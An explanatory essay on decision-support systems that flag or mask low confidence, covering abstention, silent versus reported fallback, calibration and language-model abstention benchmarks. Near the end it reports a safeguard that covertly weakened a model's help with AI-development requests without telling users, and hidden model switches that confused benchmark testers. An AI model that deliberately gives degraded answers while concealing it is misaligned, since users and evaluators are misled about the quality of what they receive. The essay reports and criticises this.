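# Flagging or Masking Low Confidence in Decision-Support Systems

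## What a system can do when it is unsure

A decision-support system produces output that a person or another system uses to make a decision. Examples include hospital risk scores, ships' navigation displays and AI advisers. Sometimes the system lacks what it needs to produce a good output, because a sensor stops, a data field arrives empty, or a case is unlike anything in the data used to build the model. Designers have to decide in advance whether the system will then stop and show that it has stopped, or carry on with a substitute.

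Suppose a hospital ward uses software that calculates a patient's risk score by adding up zero to four points for each of six organ systems, with more points meaning worse function. If the score is ten or more, the nurse calls the intensive-care team. The liver points depend on bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver works badly, and the software receives the bilirubin result from the laboratory over a data link. A patient has eight points from the other five organ systems and a bilirubin level that would add three, but the link breaks and the result never reaches the software.

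The software could withhold the total and show a notice that the bilirubin result is missing. Withholding an output because the system is too unsure is called abstention, and the notice is a flag, which is any visible sign that an output is uncertain or degraded. The software could also enter a normal bilirubin value, worth zero points, and display a total of 8 that looks like every other total on the ward. Producing an output a different way when the normal way fails is called fallback, and it is silent compensation if neither the user nor the maintainer is told. A third design, reported fallback, would enter the same value and display the same total, but mark the liver points as assumed and record the substitution for the hospital's technicians.

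Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, divide the options a little differently. They list four things a model can do when it is unsure: abstain, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or inform the user. Passing a case to another model is a form of fallback and, like any fallback, can be silent or reported.

Medical researchers commonly fill gaps with normal values. The sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA), a real intensive-care score, works much like the invented one. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, calculated it for 29,820 admissions to four Swedish intensive-care units. On the first day, 27.7% of the liver data were missing. They scored missing first-day values as normal and carried the last known value forward on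 later days, in line with the study that introduced the updated score. When they instead used multiple imputation, a statistical method that estimates missing values from the data that are present, the score was worse at separating patients who died from those who survived.

The crude default did better than the sophisticated one, probably because a missing value is itself informative. Doctors have less reason to order a liver test when a patient's liver gives no cause for concern. *SOFA-2 reclassification* (Kuzukıran Kocataş, 2026), a letter about another study of the same scores, raises this possibility but also warns that scoring unmeasured organs as zero may make patients look healthier than they are. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* (2026) gives the same warning about its own totals. Only 63.4% of its patients had a bilirubin measurement, and the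 rest received zero liver points.

The laboratory measured this patient's bilirubin, but the broken link lost the result. The link loses the results of sick and healthy patients alike, so this blank, unlike one left because nobody ordered the test, is no evidence that the liver is fine. Software that receives only an empty field cannot distinguish the two cases, and a default that works well on average for unordered tests can be badly wrong for lost results.

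### Fault, confidence and failure

The fault in the example is the broken link. A fault is an underlying defect, and other examples are a worn sensor or a model applied to patients unlike those it learned from. A failure is the moment when the user gets a wrong output or none. Here, that happens when the nurse reads 8 instead of the correct total, 11, and the intensive-care team gets no call. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between fault and failure, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the user. In the example, the error is the zero in place of a three.

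A fault can be present long before it causes a failure. The patient in the next bed has a healthy liver, so their true liver points are zero. The link has lost this patient's result too, but the total on the screen is still correct. If most patients on the ward have healthy livers, the link can stay broken for weeks while nearly every total is right. A fault that is present but unnoticed is called a latent fault.

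Aviation uses the term "latent failure" instead. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as a failure "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The FAA counts a part as failed once it no longer works as intended, regardless of the effect on the rest of the system. The two vocabularies are compatible because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

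They also count delivering no service as incorrect service. By that definition, abstaining is a failure, though one the user can see. A ward that withholds incomplete totals accepts a definite gap to avoid the risk of an error that the user can't see.

A system's confidence is its own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. With the liver points missing, the patient's true total could be anything from 8 to 12, and the ward's threshold for calling for help lies inside that range. A system that tracked its confidence would lower it sharply at this point, after the fault but before the failure. Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the system is right, a property called calibration. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of software that reads eye scans. If the software is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance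 of disease do show disease.

Only some faults lower a system's confidence. If the link had delivered the bilirubin result of the patient in the next bed instead of going dead, the field would have been filled, the value plausible and the confidence high. Rudner and Toner point out that a model can be wrong with high confidence when it encounters something outside its training and testing. A system can also be unsure when every part is working.

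### Chance and ignorance

Even when the bilirubin result arrives and all six organ systems can be scored, nobody can say whether this patient will survive the month. Helleberg and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of patients, one who died within thirty days and one who survived. The updated SOFA score from the first day was higher for the patient who died about 81% of the time, and it did no better among patients with complete data. Some of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, since two people with the same readings can have different outcomes. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty.

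The missing bilirubin result produces a different kind of uncertainty, usually called epistemic, which comes from what the model lacks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the standard test in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019): whether additional information could reduce the uncertainty. This is the distinction that matters for repair. When a well-built score gives a patient a 40% risk of death because four in ten such patients die, there is nothing to repair, and the honest course is to show the 40%. When the score is uncertain because a value is missing, or because it was developed without data on similar patients, somebody could in principle supply the missing information.

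The "additional information" a system needs may not be more data of the kind it already has, though people often read the term that way. Young (2026) shows this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two sites and one hidden coin flip. At the first site, each outcome is a fresh coin flip, unaffected by the hidden one. At the second, the hidden flip determines every outcome. All the training data come from the first site, and the model has to predict an outcome at the second.

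Its uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. None of this uncertainty is chance in the sense above, because anyone who had seen the hidden coin would know the answer. Yet a million more records from the first site would leave it at one bit, while a single record from the second site would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more of the same data and a part that shrinks only with data from elsewhere.

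The broken link resembles the second part. More records of the kind that still get through will not restore the lost bilirubin result; a technician has to fix the link. In general, a repair requires knowing both that the system lacks information and which source would supply it.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on the design of the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn against treating the distinction as absolute, since changing what the model takes into account can turn one into the other. If the ward's score had never used bilirubin, differences in outcome due to the liver would have looked like chance. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, find that researchers do not even agree on how to classify the errors of a badly chosen model. Some call them irreducible because no amount of data helps while the model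 stays the same, and others call them reducible because a better model would remove them.

As a sensor wears out, its readings scatter more and more widely. A model that treats all scatter as natural variation will classify this repairable defect as chance, and its uncertainty estimate won't show that anything can be fixed. It helps maintainers to know whether a specific action, such as replacing a sensor or retraining the model on a different group of patients, would remove the uncertainty.

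### Detection and compensation

Finding out that something is wrong and keeping the output going in spite of it are separate functions. A system can have either one without the other. The ward's score could work in any of these ways:

| Detects the fault | Compensates for it | What happens when the link goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The link delivers a garbled number, the software adds it in, and the total is wrong. |
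| Yes | No | The software finds the field empty, withholds the total and shows a notice. |
| No | Yes | The software always uses the middle value of the last three bilirubin results on record and never checks whether today's has arrived. |
| Yes | Yes | The software finds the field empty and enters a normal value. |

Engineers deliberately use compensation without detection. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a designer can have compensation start only when the system has found an error, or can leave it running all the time, whether or not there is an error. The FAA's guidance also separates the two functions, listing backup systems and the announcement of failures as separate entries among its eleven principles of fail-safe design. It adds that one principle alone is seldom enough.

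When a system can both detect missing values and fill them in, it matters whether it keeps a note of which values were missing. A program has to check whether a field is empty before filling it, so it briefly holds the information a technician would want. If it then writes a normal value into the field without noting the substitution, that information is lost, and any program that reads the record later will find a complete set of values.

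Masking occurs when compensation keeps the output normal and so removes the evidence of a fault. The system may discard a finding, as here, or it may compensate constantly and so never produce one. Avižienis and colleagues use the word for the second case. They warn that such masking "will conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", and add that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with detection. Suppose the hospital had installed two links from the laboratory, and the software took whichever result came through. If one link failed, the totals would stay correct, and the ward would depend on a single link while everyone believed it had two. Not all designs include detection, and real transport accidents have followed this pattern.

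### The operator and the maintainer

Masking removes a signal that both the operator (the nurse) and the maintainer (the hospital technician) could use. The nurse has to decide now, would interpret a total of 8 differently if told that the liver points were assumed, and might settle the matter in minutes by phoning the laboratory. The technician has no decision to make about this patient but could repair the fault, and needs to know which link is down, since when, and how many results it has lost.

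Safety rules have not always addressed both the people who use a system and the people who maintain it. The FAA covered both in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in December 2022, which described a latent failure as one "not apparent to the flightcrew or maintenance personnel". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. It recommends that the output of such software show the clinician relevant unknowns, for example "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values", which closely fits the ward's problem. The guidance is not binding, and this recommendation is meant to help the clinician make a judgment about a patient, so a hospital could follow it fully and still have no one responsible for hearing about the link.

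Nurses and technicians both need to know when the software substitutes an assumed value. If the screen marks the liver points as assumed but no one tells the technicians, nurses will work around the same missing data night after night. If the software only logs the substitution, the technicians may fix the link by morning, but that is too late for the patient whose score of 8 should have been 11. Avižienis and colleagues define corrective maintenance as the removal of faults that have produced errors "and have been reported", so a fault hidden by compensation does not become maintenance work until someone reports it.

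Stopping can also cause harm. Ruggieri and Pugnana hold that in many high-stakes fields abstaining is a better strategy than risking a wrong output. That seems right for a routine morning review, when the nurse can wait for the laboratory. The ward is then in a safe state, meaning that the system can stop without causing harm. At three in the morning, with a patient getting worse and one nurse for the whole ward, a total that leaves out the liver may be better than no total, provided the nurse knows what it leaves out. The designers of any decision-support system, including the ward's, have to decide when it should stop, when it should carry on, and who has to know that it is carrying on.

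## How a system detects uncertainty and decides to stop

The ward's software could easily detect a lost bilirubin result because it leaves an empty field. But many inputs that lead to a wrong output are complete and look ordinary, so a system needs to estimate from the case itself how likely it is to be wrong. Stopping requires two parts, either of which can fail while the other works. A detector gives each case a measure of confidence, and a rule uses that measure to decide whether to answer or abstain.

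### Detectors

A system can detect uncertainty with no extra computation by using the model's own probabilities. A classifier, which sorts cases into categories, calculates a probability for each category, and designers commonly treat the largest one as its confidence. That number is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. Language models likewise compute a probability for each fragment of text they write. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that these probabilities were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice tests and poorly calibrated on open questions.

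A second approach is to collect several answers to the same case, from several models or from one model asked repeatedly, and measure how much they disagree. Asking one model repeatedly can miss errors, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it consistently. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes how Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT addressed this by comparing a model's answer with those of models trained by other companies. On ten tasks, a measure combining this disagreement with the model's own consistency identified unreliable answers better than either did alone. Disagreement between models worked best on questions with one correct answer and may work less well on open-ended ones, where two good answers can differ.

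Novelty tests check whether the input resembles the training data, without considering the output. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Other designs train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and treat a badly rebuilt input as a sign of something new. These tests miss ambiguity, because a patient who closely resembles hundreds in the training data may still fit two diagnoses equally well. Language models have a similar problem with questions that have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that the signal separating right answers from wrong ones differs from the signal separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a single threshold cannot detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

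Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. Suppose a hospital wants the set to include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses and gives each a misfit score, for example one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the true diagnosis's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the true diagnosis has at least a 90% chance of being on the list. The software can give a diagnosis as its answer when it is the only one listed, and flag the case as uncertain when there are several.

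*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that conformal prediction can be added to a finished model and needs few assumptions. The important one is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. When a hospital buys a different scanner, the statistical guarantee no longer holds, but the software keeps producing lists of possible answers as before.

A designer can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, so it can be wrong in the same way. Training can improve it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that gives the model one point for a correct answer, then subtracts the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model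 that answers wrongly loses 0.81 points if it stated 90% confidence and 0.04 if it stated 20%.

### Chow's rule

To turn confidence into a decision, the designer has to know what errors and reviews cost. The standard rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose an error costs 10 dollars, a review by a person costs 1 dollar and a correct answer costs nothing. If the chance of error is *p*, answering costs 10*p* dollars on average and abstaining costs 1 dollar, so the system should abstain when *p* exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. Ruggieri and Pugnana caution that these costs are hard to set and depend heavily on context.

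The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. If a model reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them, it answers because its estimated chance of error, 0.05, is below the threshold. The true chance is 0.2, so the system should have abstained. Over 100 such cases, the model makes 20 errors at a total cost of 200, with no sign of the problem on the screen. Sending all 100 cases to a person would have cost 100.

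Poor calibration leads to a wrong decision only when the reported and true chances of error fall on opposite sides of the threshold for abstaining. If an error is 50 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 0.02, and an overconfident model still abstains correctly as long as the chance of error it reports is above 0.02. The same model can therefore be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

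Engineers can check calibration by grouping past cases by reported confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share the model got right. They can correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, a common method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant to fit cases the model did not train on. Like conformal prediction, temperature scaling depends on new cases resembling the ones used for the adjustment.

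### Answer rate and error rate

Designers who cannot quantify the harm of errors can choose a confidence threshold by its effect on the error rate among the answers given and on the share of cases answered. If errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases, raising the threshold lowers both. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two ways to choose the threshold. A designer can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as it allows, or set a minimum share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. To answer 80% of cases, the designer sorts a set of past cases by confidence and puts the threshold just above the lowest fifth.

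Arora and colleagues trained a small language model to either solve mathematics problems or write "I don't know". An instruction set how cautious the model should be. They tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. From the least cautious setting to the most cautious, the share of problems answered wrongly fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

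The 8.9% is a share of all problems, including those the model declined. The boldest setting can have solved at most 20.9% of them, so the cautious setting solved at most 17.8%. The cautious setting therefore answered at most about 27% of the problems, and at least a third of its answers were wrong. It is much less likely to mislead a student who asks it a question, but if it does answer, the student still has good reason to doubt the answer.

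Formal guarantees have the same ambiguity. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) studies chains of models in which each stage either accepts its own answer or passes the question on. It aims to limit the probability that some stage accepts a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question. A question that every stage rejects counts as zero risk, so a chain that answered nothing would have zero risk overall. A buyer comparing two systems needs both the answer rate and the error rate for each, and needs to know whether the error rate is a share of all cases or only of answered ones.

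### Whoever takes the case

The calculation for Chow's rule gave review a fixed cost of 1, as though reviewers never made mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong on a share *h* of the cases received, abstaining costs 1 + 10*h*, and the system should abstain only when its own chance of error exceeds 0.1 + *h*. If *h* is 15%, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on the cases the system would refer, rather than on all of a doctor's patients, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

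*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, an early demonstration presented by Konuk, Welch and colleagues at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established which tumours were cancer, and 66 doctors had read the scans, about 14 per patient. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier and calculated how many errors the classifier and doctors would have made in total if the classifier had decided the cases above a confidence threshold and doctors had decided the rest.

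Doctors also made more errors on the scans where the classifier was less sure, but below a certain confidence they made fewer than the classifier did. Referring those scans to doctors produced better results than either the doctors or the classifier alone. Referring scans above that confidence made the combined results worse, because the classifier read them better than the doctors did. The usual curve of error rate against answer rate doesn't show this because it leaves out the referred cases. By that measure, the ideal model would never answer.

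The best share of cases for the classifier to decide depended on the method used to detect uncertainty. The classifier and doctors together did best when the classifier decided 60% of cases with one method and 95% with another, temperature scaling. On images from familiar hospitals and devices, temperature scaling was unremarkable on standard measures but supported doctors best. On images from unfamiliar devices, the classifier and doctors together scored about 4% higher than either alone on a measure that counts both missed cancers and false alarms, and this used 75% less of the doctors' time.

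These results combine readings that doctors had already made, so they cannot show how doctors would react to a scan that the AI had declined to read. The test set for familiar settings included only 278 patients. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on one hospital's data may not suit another hospital or device. More referrals were needed in unfamiliar settings, where a hospital has the least data for choosing the threshold.

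When a program takes over a case from a model that has stopped, it may need the model's reason for stopping. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a shop-management assistant in which a coordinating model sends requests to smaller specialised models. They trained the smaller models to give one of four reasons when they abstain: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the model lacks the necessary function, or the request belongs with another model. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question or send the request elsewhere. The share of correct responses from the smaller models rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

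### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) is the broadest test of whether language models abstain when they should. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that models should decline include those with no known answer, false assumptions or missing details. One question, about how much of a drug to give a dog, includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A response counts as abstention if it declines to give a definite answer, for example with "I don't know" or a note about what is missing. A language model scores the responses, and its scores matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

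Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to abstention. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions, where such training usually improves performance. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer.

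Newer models do better on some kinds of question than on others. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, all of which now have newer versions, on one dataset from each of the benchmark's six categories. The table shows how often each model abstained, as a percentage of the questions that called for abstention.

| Why the model should abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
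|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100.0 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| The user's intent is unclear | 100.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| The model's information may be out of date | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |
| The problem lacks a needed detail | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| The question assumes something false | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |

Some of these samples look small, since 92.9% matches 13 out of 14. The low scores on outdated information may also be partly an artefact. According to Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a UK government version of the test, the original study used sets of these questions from October and December 2024. A model trained on later text could know the new answers and be right to give them. This does not explain the weak results on missing details and false assumptions.

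A model that abstains often may also decline questions it should answer. In an Inspect Evals run on about 2,100 of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on 65.7% of those it should have declined, but only 54.2% of its abstentions were warranted. In contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues had found that models seldom abstained needlessly.

Results from later in 2026 depend heavily on the task. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about a supplied passage, including some that the passage does not answer. Leading commercial models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open models without special training wrongly answered 29% to 51%. Models that carry out tasks have more trouble abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the model should carry out and one it should not. The models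 were right on 80.6% of the first kind and 59.1% of the second, and the best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

At least part of the problem lies in the stopping rule, because systems often do detect uncertainty. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) asked small reasoning models for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gave the rate only for the time after the sixteenth minute. The models often pointed out such gaps in the questions in their written reasoning. But even after identifying what was missing, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

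Li and Gu then trained the model on that one problem. They gave a copy of the model a two-sentence instruction allowing it to abstain, then adjusted the original, without the instruction, to behave like the copy. After ten updates, its accuracy on unanswerable questions, including history and graduate-level science, rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When they put the missing rate back into the training problem, the gain disappeared. One payphone problem can hardly have taught the model to spot gaps in history questions, so it must already have had that ability but did not reliably act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models.

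### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes guessing to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who tune their models to such tests will get models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit.

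*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state a confidence target *t*, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. This is equivalent to the earlier example of Chow's rule, which had costs of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a review and 10 for an error. Subtracting each cost from 1 gives scores of 1, 0 and −9, so the threshold is the same, a 10% chance of error.

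Experiments support the claim that rewards shape guessing. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. When the model was rewarded only for clearing the board, it hit mines increasingly often towards the end, when guessing was the only way left to score. When it also got half credit for stopping safely, it hit mines in 6.0% of games instead of 17.0%, and cleared the board in 77.4% instead of 67.4%. The researchers suggest that safe play led to positions that were easier to finish.

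Rewarding a model for abstaining can stop it from learning to solve problems. In the mathematics experiments, a smaller model that received 0.4 points for abstaining under a standard training method learned to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, a model that solves few problems gains more from abstaining than from trying. Once it almost always abstains, it makes too few attempts for the training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues had to change the training objective so that it continued to train the model towards solutions.

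Telling models about a penalty for wrong answers without training them for it also does little, at least for the models tested in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to decline most of them. Kalai and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on developers training models against the new scores, because adding the target to a test's instructions would only measure the problem.

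### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Chow's rule can fail even with a well-calibrated model, because calibration is an average. Suppose a model reports 92% confidence on 200 cases and is right on 92% of them. It passes a check that compares confidence with accuracy, and with the threshold at a 10% chance of error, it answers them all. But suppose the cases come equally from two groups, and the model is right 99% of the time on the first and 85% on the second. The second group should go to a reviewer. At this threshold, one error counts as much as ten reviews, so the group's 15 errors count as much as 150 reviews, while reviewing all its cases would take only 100.

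*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much of this variation a model's confidence conceals. The estimates were substantial for language models answering questions, though lower for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. The method also identifies the groups on which a model is over- or underconfident. Using it to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

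Conformal guarantees can have the same defect, since an error rate guaranteed across all patients may be exceeded in one group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how far the error rate in the worst-served group exceeds the guaranteed rate. Such checks work only if the groups can be defined and each has enough labelled cases.

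No confidence threshold catches every error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheap model that graded pieces of work and passed its low-confidence verdicts to a language model. On most of the test sets, the cheap model's errors were concentrated among its less confident verdicts. But the errors that both models made were most common where the cheap model's confidence was highest, at 80.5% to 92.8% depending on the test set. The system never passed those verdicts on, and the language model would seldom have corrected them if it had.

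If the ward's link delivers another patient's bilirubin result, the system still reports the total score with its usual high confidence. A confidence threshold strict enough to withhold that score would also withhold all the ordinary ones. Comparing the patient number on the laboratory result with the one on the screen would catch the error without relying on confidence.

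## How fallback removes the evidence of a fault

People usually discover a broken part when something stops working. If software uses a substitute for it, the work continues and that clue disappears. Each form of fallback hides a different clue and leaves different traces, so where a maintainer has to look depends on which form was used.

### Filled-in values

The simplest fallback is a fixed default value, such as the zero the ward assumes for the liver. An assumed zero looks just like a genuine one, so the fault is visible only across many records. If the link is down for a week, every patient that week appears to have a healthy liver, and a technician who counted the zeros might become suspicious.

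Software can instead estimate the missing value from the patient's other data, as multiple imputation does. An estimate may suit the patient better than a fixed default, but it also removes the pattern that a default leaves across many records. Estimates vary from patient to patient, much as real results do, and a sensible method keeps them within the plausible range, so neither a count of repeated values nor a range check would find them.

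A third option is to keep using the last good value. If a patient's bilirubin result arrived on Monday and the link then broke, the software can use Monday's result again on Tuesday and Wednesday. The number is a real measurement from the right patient, but its age is hidden. A perfectly flat line on the patient's chart is evidence of this reuse, since repeated measurements nearly always differ a little. Carrying a value forward does little harm while a patient is stable and the most harm when the liver is failing quickly.

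Filled-in values can also distort a system's estimate of its own confidence. Kubillus and Obermeier (2026), in *Missing Something?*, point out that current methods for calculating an AI system's confidence ignore the uncertainty that missing inputs add, so the system may be overconfident in those cases. Their correction improved calibration on four datasets without reducing the accuracy of the predictions.

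### What an average hides

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has an input's real value and 60% of the time when software has filled the value in. If 20% of cases have a filled-in value, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. A hospital that tracks only overall accuracy sees a drop of six percentage points, which it could easily attribute to a change in its patients. If it separates the cases with real values from those with filled-in ones, it sees a gap of 30 points. Even if half of cases have a filled-in value, overall accuracy is 75%.

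The split also makes the problem much easier to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose the hospital learns the outcomes of 100 cases a week. On average, the model makes 16 errors, eight in the 80 complete cases and eight in the 20 filled-in ones. A model that was still right 90% of the time would make 16 or more errors in 100 cases about one week in 25, so the staff might reasonably wait for more data. But it would make eight or more errors in the 20 filled-in cases only about one week in 2,400.

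A confidence threshold won't help if the model reports 90% confidence in all 100 cases. At the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, the model would answer every case, even though its errors in the 20 filled-in cases would cost four times as much as sending those cases to a reliable reviewer.

When software fills in missing data, a team that sees average accuracy slip from 90% to 84% may decide that the model is out of date and retrain it, even though the fault is in the data supply. If the software logs each substitution, the team can see the share of filled-in values rise on the first day, before it knows whether any prediction was wrong.

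Some missing values are not worth waiting for. *Could Collecting Missing Values During Inference Change the Prediction* presents a framework for telling an operator whether the missing values might change the decision. The ward can check this by adding up the points. For the patient with eight points from the other organ systems, the liver points could decide whether the total reaches ten, so the nurse should get the result. If a patient has three points from the other systems, the total can reach at most seven, so the nurse can proceed without it.

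### Retries

When a request to another computer fails, software often sends it again. If a retry succeeds, the user sees only the success, and the failed attempts are not visible outside the program.

Suppose the ward's software tries up to three times to fetch each laboratory result, and failures are independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, all three fail for one result in a million. If the link deteriorates until 10% of attempts fail, the software loses only one result in a thousand. A ward that requests 200 results a day would lose about one every five days, while the link would fail about 22 times a day. The evidence of the deterioration is in the number of attempts and the slightly longer waits.

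Retries hide intermittent faults much better than complete ones. If the link is dead, all three attempts fail and the software has to do something else. A loose connector that interrupts the link for a second at a time can go unrepaired for months, even though its failures may be an early warning of a complete break.

### A substitute model

A cheap model can also pass an entire case to a stronger one when its confidence is low. The user gets an answer either way and may not know which model produced it. If the cheap model starts to do badly on a new kind of question, the stronger one handles more of the cases and the answers stay good. This hides the cheap model's decline, and the clearest sign of it may be a larger bill for the stronger model.

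The substitute can also be the weaker model. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a language model with separate classifiers that check for possible misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers it instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

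The risk of misuse, rather than low confidence, triggers this fallback. Fable 5 may be quite capable of answering a flagged chemistry question, while it still answers a history question it is unsure about. But a user who did not know about a switch would mistake the weaker model's answer for Fable 5's best.

One safeguard in the launch version of Claude Fable 5 made the model give less effective help with requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer who received poor code for training a model could not tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had weakened its answer. Researchers and developers objected within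 hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible.

The version for developers who build Anthropic's models into their own products is more explicit. According to the company's guide *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request gets a refusal by default, but the developer can choose to have another model answer it. The reply then names the model that wrote it, marks where one model took over from another and lists every attempt. Server overloads and errors do not trigger the fallback, so those faults remain visible.

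Developers can still miss some substitutions. For about an hour after a switch, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model. Those replies carry no takeover mark because no model declined the new message, so a program that counted only the marks would record the first substitution in a long conversation and miss the rest. The program has to read the list of attempts to count them all.

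Independent testers had a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. One of them, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the right answers to about 38% of those questions, even though the two overall scores were almost the same.

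Telling users about a switch also helps correct the trigger. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension in June, it introduced a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. A programmer who sees a notice of the switch can complain that the request was harmless, whereas one who sees no notice would know only that the answer was disappointing.

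### When a model has to choose the fallback

A fallback can work only if the system uses it when needed, and some systems leave that decision to a model. If the model fails to choose a needed fallback, the error may leave even less evidence than a silent substitution, because the model has picked a valid option and the software has carried it out normally.

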